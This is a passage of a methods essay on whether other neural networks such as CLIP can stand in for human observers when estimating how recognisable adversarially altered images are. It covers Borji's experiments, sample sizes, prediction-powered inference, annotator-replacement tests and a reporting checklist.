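The best case for using other networks in place of people comes from a larger experiment in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (Feather, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023). The researchers adjusted random noise until a network's internal responses to it closely matched those to a photograph. The network then gave the image the same label as the photograph. About 20 people per experiment labelled such images, choosing from 16 categories.

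When the match was at a late stage of the network, people's accuracy was often close to chance. Other networks were similarly inaccurate. Across 219 stages of various networks, the other networks' average accuracy correlated strongly with human accuracy. Feather and colleagues conclude that each network ignores some differences between images that neither people nor other networks ignore.

That correlation supports using other networks to predict which images people will find harder, but it doesn't show that the networks are as accurate as people. It also uses the average accuracy of more than 20 networks, which is likely to be steadier than any single network's.

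Borji's figures show that a strong correlation does not guarantee similar accuracy. Over the five levels in the first table, the second classifier's accuracy has a correlation of 0.999 with people's, yet it is 40 points higher than theirs at level 16. Two curves that both fall as the alteration grows will usually be strongly correlated, even if they are far apart.

A straight line fitted to those five points would predict human accuracy on the altered pictures almost perfectly, but it fails on noise. At noise level 2.5, where the second classifier gets 54% of the pictures right, the line predicts that people will get 19% right, but they got 81%. A stand-in that predicts human accuracy well on one kind of alteration can be useless on another, even when the photographs, labels and pixel distance are the same.

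Feather and colleagues could see the largest effects by looking at examples, but they still ran controlled experiments because natural images vary so much that they could not predict the results with certainty.

### Pictures made for other networks

The second classifier's accuracy also depends heavily on which network the alteration was designed for and which one labels the images. Borji trained a small vision transformer as a third network and compared all the pairs at level 12.

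| Pictures altered for | ResNet-18 correct | VGG-11 correct | Vision transformer correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 100% | 50% | 25% |
| VGG-11 | 23% | 100% | 22% |
| Vision transformer | 13% | 16% | 100% |

People saw only pictures altered for ResNet-18, and got 9% of them right at this level. Using the transformer instead of VGG-11 as the stand-in would have halved the estimate of human accuracy, from 50% to 25%. This is partly because the transformer is less accurate than VGG-11 on unaltered pictures (83.2% against 90.2%), but Borji found that it also loses more of its accuracy when the pictures are altered.

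He had expected the transformer to do better, because transformers tend to rely on shape more than convolutional networks do, and the alteration leaves outlines more intact than texture. Its poor result suggests that the remaining outlines weren't enough for this network. The result doesn't show whether the outlines help people, who weren't tested on pictures with only the outlines left.

The advantage over noise also shrinks when the alteration is designed for the transformer. At level 8, ResNet-18 labels 16% of these pictures correctly, compared with 10% of the matched noisy ones. That difference is 6 points, whereas it was 49 for pictures altered for ResNet-18 and labelled by VGG-11. Borji reports a gap of about 86 points for the transformer's pictures and calls it the largest human–model gap in the study, but no person labelled any of them, so the figure measures how poorly one network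 recognises pictures altered for another.

The second classifier's accuracy also depends on the method of alteration. Borji compared four versions of the method at a pixel distance of about 8, with ResNet-18 as the tested network, and the second classifier's accuracy ranged from 62% to 83%. Whether human accuracy would vary as much is unknown.

### ImageNet pictures, without people

Borji repeated the experiment with larger photographs from ten ImageNet classes. The tested network, ResNet-152, and the second classifier, VGG-16, were both convolutional. At level 30, VGG-16 labelled 12.5% of the altered pictures and 15.5% of the noisy ones correctly. Both figures are so close to the 10% expected from guessing among ten labels that VGG-16 could hardly show a difference in recognisability if there was one. Borji therefore turned to CLIP.

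CLIP's results put the two conditions in the opposite order from the results with the small pictures. At level 100, the strongest, CLIP got 33% of the altered pictures and 61% of the noisy ones right.

| Pictures | CLIP, altered | CLIP, noise | Advantage for altered | People's advantage for altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, level 8 | 66% | 17% | +49 | −7 |
| ImageNet, level 100 | 33% | 61% | −28 | Not tested |

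Borji concludes that on ImageNet the alteration destroys a picture's content faster than noise does, and that the altered pictures are adversarial for people too. The first claim is true of the content that CLIP uses, since the altered and noisy versions are the same pixel distance from the original, except for the effect of clipping. The second claim is untested because there are no human answers for these pictures.

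CLIP's results on CIFAR-10 give some reason to expect that people would also find the altered ImageNet pictures harder than the noisy ones. On CIFAR-10, CLIP scored higher than people on altered pictures and lower on noisy ones. If the same were true on ImageNet, the gap for people would be even larger than CLIP's 28 points. But nobody knows whether it is. The ImageNet pictures are 224 pixels wide, the size that CLIP's encoder takes, whereas the CIFAR-10 pictures had to be enlarged sevenfold. The alteration was also designed for a different network.

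Using CLIP's 33% in place of human accuracy would put the gap on ImageNet at +67 points, because ResNet-152 is fixed at 100%. The gap would disappear only if people recognised every picture, which seems unlikely when the pictures are altered this heavily. But human accuracy could easily differ from CLIP's by 20 or 30 points in either direction, as it did at level 8 on the small pictures.

### How many judgements would settle it

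The pilot was large enough to detect an advantage as big as the one measured with the second classifier. Detecting a difference between 64% and 15% with 80% power takes about 15 independent judgements per condition, and the pilot had about 19.

The difference in people's own results at level 5, 63% against 50%, is much harder to confirm. *Statistical primer*, a guide for medical studies, gives the usual sample-size formula. By that formula, each condition needs about 227 independent judgements, 12 times as many as in the pilot. If the true difference is 13 points, a study of the pilot's size has only about a 13% chance of detecting it.

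If each person gives four answers per condition, and differences between people account for 5% of the variation, the requirement rises to about 261 judgements, or 66 people. This is probably an overestimate, because everyone does both conditions, so differences in general ability mostly cancel.

The 13-point difference comes from the pilot, so it would be safer to plan for the smallest difference that matters. If that is 10 points (60% against 50%), the same design needs 111 people.

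Participants in the study by Peterson and colleagues labelled 200 pictures in about 15 minutes. At that speed, a session of 52 pictures, like those in Borji's pilot, would take about four minutes, and 111 sessions would take a little over seven hours of people's time. Heavily altered pictures may take longer to judge, but at half the speed the total would still be under 15 hours.

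## Checking and correcting a stand-in with human answers

A few hundred human answers can show where a stand-in is accurate enough to use. Where it isn't, the same answers can correct its estimate, so the experimenter can still use thousands of pictures that no person has labelled.

### The procedure

1. Define the human quantity. "Human recognition" is too vague, but "the share of pictures that adults label correctly from a list of 16, with unlimited viewing time" is precise. If the claim concerns a difference between two conditions, that difference is the quantity to check.
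2. Fix the stand-in's version, picture size, label sentences or prompt, and scoring rule.
3. Set a margin, meaning the largest error that would leave the study's conclusion intact.
4. Draw a random sample of the actual test pictures at every distortion level in every condition.
5. Have people and the stand-in label the sampled pictures.
6. Calculate the stand-in's accuracy minus people's, with a confidence interval, for each level and condition. Do the same for each difference between conditions.
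7. Use the stand-in's raw figure only where the whole interval lies inside the margin. Elsewhere, correct it or rely on the human answers.
8. Repeat the check after any change to the distortion, the pictures, the model version or the prompt.

*Using Large Language Models as Low-Cost Statistical Estimators for Human-Response Data* (2026) proposes a similar rule for replacing survey or experiment participants with a language model. The model's estimates must pass an equivalence test with a margin set in advance. If the study compares two groups, the test must cover the difference between the groups.

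Passing such a test takes many human answers. Suppose a stand-in is exactly as accurate as people at some level of distortion, but on a quarter of the pictures only one of the two is right. For an 80% chance of showing that the two accuracies are within 10 points of each other, the experimenter needs about (1.645 + 1.28)² × 0.25 / 0.10² = 214 independent pictures at that level. Measuring human accuracy to within 10 points takes only 96 human answers. If a study needs only that one figure, asking people directly takes fewer answers than proving that the stand-in can replace them.

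Researchers have to fix the stand-in in advance because the choice of model and prompt can determine the result. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) reports that, in its tests on text labelling, at least one combination of model and prompt led to a wrong conclusion in 96.3% of cases. Restricting the choice to the best models lowered this to 66.5%. A researcher who tries several prompts and keeps the one with the most interesting gap could easily pick a combination that leads to a wrong conclusion.

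Repeating the check matters because a model's agreement with people depends on the task. *More Accurate, Less Human* ranked 45 models by that agreement on four grouping tasks, and the rank correlations between tasks were only 0.15 to 0.62. The study used only published human data, which can rule out poor stand-ins without collecting new answers. Such data can't replace step 4 unless they cover the same pictures and task.

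### A high correlation can hide a wrong difference

The invented accuracies below show why one overall correlation is a poor check.

| Level | People, blur | People, noise | Noise minus blur | Stand-in, blur | Stand-in, noise | Noise minus blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92% | 95% | +3 | 96% | 91% | −5 |
| 2 | 76% | 84% | +8 | 85% | 75% | −10 |
| 3 | 48% | 58% | +10 | 60% | 46% | −14 |
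| 4 | 20% | 28% | +8 | 31% | 18% | −13 |

The correlation between people's accuracies and the stand-in's is 0.94 over all eight pairs, and above 0.99 within each kind of distortion. Their average accuracies are also almost equal, at 62.6% and 62.8%. But at every level of distortion, people are more accurate on the noisy pictures than on the others, while the stand-in is less accurate on them. Like the correlation of 0.999 described earlier, the overall correlation is high only because all the accuracies fall as the distortion gets stronger.

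With Borji's small pictures, for example, CLIP did far better at level 8 on the altered pictures than on the noisy ones, but people did not.

*This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) explains that this can happen whenever a model's errors depend on the condition, even if its average error is zero and most of its answers are right. It cites a simulation by Egami and colleagues in which 90%-accurate labels produced 95% confidence intervals that contained the true value only about 40% of the time.

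Experiments that replace participants with language models show the same weakness. According to Hullman and colleagues, Cui and colleagues repeated 156 psychology and management experiments with such models and reproduced up to 81% of the main effects. But depending on the model, they also got significant results for up to 83% of the effects that had not been significant with people. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) found that some models matched the direction of human effects while others exaggerated or distorted their size. These studies concern opinions and decisions, so the percentages don't carry over to pictures. But they show that reproducing known effects is weak evidence that a model can stand in for people if it also produces effects that people don't show.

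### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference, introduced by Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, combines a few human answers with many model answers. Let h be 1 if a person labels a picture correctly and 0 otherwise, and let f be the same for the stand-in. The stand-in labels N pictures without human answers and a further n pictures that people have also labelled. The estimate of human accuracy is

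estimate = (average of f on the N pictures) + (average of h − f on the n pictures)

The first term is precise because N is large, but it includes the stand-in's bias. The second term measures that bias and removes it. The standard error is

√( Var(f)/N + Var(h − f)/n )

If the stand-in usually gets the same result as people, h − f is nearly always 0, so its variance is small and a few human answers are enough.

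Suppose N = 5,000, n = 200 and the stand-in labels 60% of the pictures correctly. With a weak stand-in, the stand-in is right and the person wrong on 20% of all pictures, and the reverse is true on 5%. The average of h − f is then 0.05 − 0.20 = −0.15, and the estimate is 45%. The variance of h − f is 0.25 − 0.15² = 0.2275, so the standard error is √(0.24/5,000 + 0.2275/200) = 0.034. The 200 human answers alone would give a standard error of 0.035, so a stand-in used this way barely improves precision.

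For a good stand-in, the two error rates might be 4% and 1%. The estimate is then 57%, with a standard error of 1.7 percentage points. Getting that precision from people alone would take about 835 answers.

| | Weak stand-in | Good stand-in |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected figure | 60% | 60% |
| Corrected estimate of human accuracy | 45% | 57% |
| Standard error, 200 human answers alone | 0.035 | 0.035 |
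| Standard error, corrected | 0.034 | 0.017 |
| Number of human answers it is worth | 209 | 835 |
| The same with a tuned weight | 275 | 896 |

Even the weak stand-in does no harm here, because the human answers remove its 15-point bias. Without them, a researcher would report the wrong figure, 60%, with a misleadingly small standard error of 0.007.

The last row comes from a refinement by Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, which gives the stand-in a weight λ:

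estimate = (average of h) + λ · (average of f on the N pictures − average of f on the n pictures)

Setting λ = 1 gives the original method, and setting λ = 0 leaves out the stand-in. The best weight is Cov(h, f) / [(1 + n/N) · Var(f)], which is about 0.52 for the weak stand-in and 0.87 for the good one. With that weight, the 200 human answers and the weak stand-in together are equivalent to 275 human answers, so a mediocre stand-in can still save some work.

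### How much a stand-in can save

*Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (Chen, Guo and Li, 2026) gives a rule of thumb that, for large N, a stand-in reduces the number of human answers needed by a fraction of about R², the squared correlation between h and f. R² is 0.28 for the weak stand-in and 0.81 for the good one.

In object recognition, an R² of 0.81 is probably out of reach. A stand-in's prediction is based only on the picture, so it can't account for one person recognising the picture when another doesn't. If people are equally accurate, the share of the variation in their answers that depends on the picture equals the error consistency (κ) between two people. With one human answer per picture, R² can't be higher than κ. In the 2021 data from Geirhos and colleagues, κ between people was near 0.4, so even the best possible predictor would reduce the number of human answers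 needed by only about 40%.

CLIP would reduce the number of human answers needed by much less. Its κ with people in those data was 0.28. For two observers with similar accuracies, κ is also the correlation between their results, so R² is about 0.08, and 200 human answers combined with CLIP's would give roughly the same precision as 216 human answers alone. Using CLIP's probability for the correct label as f, instead of whether its answer was right or wrong, might help, because f would then be higher for a near miss than for a confident error.

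Model predictions have also only slightly reduced the need for human answers in other fields. Hullman and colleagues report that adding 100,000 model predictions to 10,000 human decisions about moral dilemmas was equivalent to having at most 11,275 human decisions, and that the gain in two social surveys was up to 14%. They expect larger gains for labelling text and images, where people disagree less. Heavily distorted images are an exception because people often disagree about them.

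Estimating a difference between two conditions depends on a different correlation. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026), a study of machine translation scores, showed that the saving in human annotation is then the squared correlation between the human difference and the model's difference on the same items. Suppose people label both a blurred and a noisy version of each photograph. A stand-in may predict well which photographs are hard in both versions, but not which version of a photograph is harder. It then reduces the number of human labels needed to estimate accuracy on each version, but not the number needed to estimate the difference.

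The weight λ can also reduce precision, because the experimenter has to estimate it from the human answers. *PPI++* describes the tuned method as essentially never worse than using human answers alone, but this relies on large samples. *No Free Lunch* (2025) shows that in small samples the method helps only if the correlation between the stand-in's scores and the human answers exceeds a minimum, and that with no correlation it always does worse. For normally distributed scores and a very large N, the textbook minimum is 1/√(n − 2), which is 0.07 with 200 human answers but 0.24 with 20. A pilot with 20 human answers per condition could therefore lose precision by including a stand-in like CLIP.

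### What the correction assumes

The n pictures with human answers must be a random sample from the same population as the N pictures without them. In the invented table, the stand-in is on average 9 points too high on blur and about 9 too low on noise. Subtracting 9 points from its noise figures, based on a check of blurred pictures, would double the error. The same applies to distortion levels, so each level needs its own correction, or at least its own share of the sample.

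Random sampling also rules out asking people only about pictures CLIP was unsure of. Hullman and colleagues describe a related method in which some pictures can be more likely to be selected than others, as long as the researcher knows each picture's chance of selection and weights the answers accordingly.

*Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) stresses that the stand-in must be independent of the human answers used to correct it. If a researcher picks the prompt that best fits 200 human answers and then uses the same 200 for the correction, the stand-in looks better than it is and the interval is too narrow. The simplest remedy is to choose the prompt using a separate set of human answers. If there are too few answers to set some aside, the method in *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Zrnic and Candès, 2023) rotates which part of them trains the model and which part corrects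 it.

The standard error also assumes that the pictures and answers are independent. If each person gives several answers, or the sample includes several distorted copies of one photograph, the experimenter has to allow for that as in any human study, for example by resampling both people and photographs. The stand-in can't make up for having few people, because it has no information about how people differ. With very small samples, the formula can also give an interval that is far too narrow. For example, if 20 human answers all match the stand-in's results exactly, the estimated variance of h − f is zero.

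### The alternative annotator test

Researchers who use a model to label data often want to know whether it can replace one of their human labellers, whom they call annotators. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a test that needs at least three people and 50 to 100 items that they have labelled:

1. Set one person aside. For each picture, find the share of the remaining people who chose the same label as the model, and the share who chose the same label as the person set aside.
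2. Count how often the model's share is at least as high as the person's, and how often the person's is at least as high as the model's. Ties count for both.
3. Test whether the model's rate is higher than the person's rate minus an allowance ε, which reflects how much cheaper the model is.
4. Repeat with each person set aside, and correct for running several tests.
5. The model passes if it wins against at least half of the people.

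Suppose that on 100 pictures the model agrees better with the others on 12, the person does on 18, and they tie on 70. Ties count for both, so the model's rate is 82% and the person's is 88%. Calderon and colleagues suggest an ε of 0.1 for online crowd workers and 0.2 for experts. With 0.2 the model clearly passes the test against this person (p = 0.006, before correction), but with 0.1 it doesn't (p = 0.23). The experimenter therefore has to choose ε before seeing the answers.

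The test adds a human benchmark. Accuracy of 80% against the majority label may be poor or excellent, depending on how well a person would do. Like misclassification agreement, the test also considers which wrong labels the model gives. It can also show that a model is suitable for some questions but not others. On photographs of skin lesions, all the models tested passed on questions about colour but did poorly on questions about shape, such as whether the lesion was asymmetrical.

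The test requires the same people to label many of the same pictures, which rarely happens online. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes that requirement. The method draws three human answers per picture, replaces one with the model's, and measures how much agreement among the three changes. It repeats this with resampled pictures, and the model passes if the data rule out a rise in disagreement of more than 10%. About 100 pictures were often enough.

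Neither test can validate a stand-in for human accuracy, because a model scores higher on both by being better than a person. Calderon and colleagues prove that the ideal model under their test always gives the majority label. In the pet experiment, the most common human answer was about 9 points more accurate than the average person, so a model with a perfect score would overestimate human accuracy by that much. Omar and colleagues tested models on the undistorted small photographs from Peterson and colleagues' study, where the average person was 94% accurate. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least that accurate passed, while none of the 36 less accurate ones did.

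That is the right outcome for someone who wants good labels, but an estimate of A_human must not be too high either. Omar and colleagues also offer a two-sided version, which fails a model that raises agreement too much. This version suits a recognition study better, but it still tests only agreement, so the accuracies must be compared separately.

Heavy distortion also makes the test unreliable, because when people are guessing, almost any replacement leaves their agreement unchanged. In simulations by Omar and colleagues, a model that answered at random began to pass the test once human agreement fell below 0.1 (1 is perfect agreement). They recommend using the test only when agreement is at least 0.2, which excludes the strongest distortion levels in many studies.

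### Defensible uses

A stand-in is useful for preparing a human study. It can flag pictures that may be mislabelled or contain two objects for a person to inspect. It can also find the rough range of distortion levels over which accuracy falls, so the pilot study with people can test fewer levels. Mistakes at this stage mostly waste time, because people still provide the final answers. Fazlija and colleagues likewise recommend GPT-4o only as a preliminary screen for altered pictures.

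Screening can still bias a study if it affects which results researchers check against human answers. A researcher who tries 50 distortions on CLIP and runs a human study only on the one with the largest gap will miss distortions that are hard for people and easy for CLIP. Hullman and colleagues point out that simulated studies tend to exaggerate effects and that their rankings are less fine-grained than they appear. Including a few randomly chosen distortions in the human study, and reporting how many the stand-in screened out, would show how much the screening missed.

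A final result about human recognition is defensible only if it uses the corrected estimate, with human answers from every condition the claim covers. An uncorrected figure is acceptable as a result about the stand-in itself. For example, a paper can report that "CLIP's accuracy fell to 24%" without collecting human answers, but that figure doesn't measure how many of those pictures people would recognise.

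### Reporting checklist

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models' chemical and biological abilities, asks for the number of people in a human baseline, their qualifications and how the researchers recruited them. It also asks for the test conditions and any differences from the model's test, and for an explanation if there is no human baseline. A recognition study with a stand-in should report these and some further details:

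- the human quantity, including the label list, the viewing time and how "cannot tell" answers count
- the number of people, photographs and judgements in each condition, and the rules for excluding people
- how the experimenter chose the pictures that people labelled
- the stand-in's exact version, image encoder, training data if known, picture size, and label sentences or prompt
- any overlap between the stand-in and the tested model, such as a shared encoder or training set
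- the margin for acceptable error, and whether the experimenter set it before seeing the answers
- the accuracy of people, the stand-in and the tested model at every level, with intervals
- the stand-in's error on each difference between conditions that the study makes a claim about
- for a corrected estimate, n, N, the weight λ, the uncorrected figure and the result from human answers alone
- which results have no human answers behind them

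The wording should name the observer every time. "Recognisable" on its own leaves open whether the study tested people or a model.

| Evidence | Suitable wording | Wording to avoid |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP's answers only | "CLIP labelled 66% of the pictures correctly." | "66% of the pictures remain recognisable." |
| Human answers | "Five people gave the correct label in 7 of 19 judgements." | "Humans recognise 37% of such pictures." |
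| Corrected estimate | "We estimate human accuracy at 45% (95% interval 39% to 51%), from 200 human answers and a model's answers to 5,000 more pictures." | "Human accuracy on 5,200 pictures was 45%." |
| Tested model minus CLIP | "The model scored 34 points higher than CLIP." | "The human–model gap is 34 points." |
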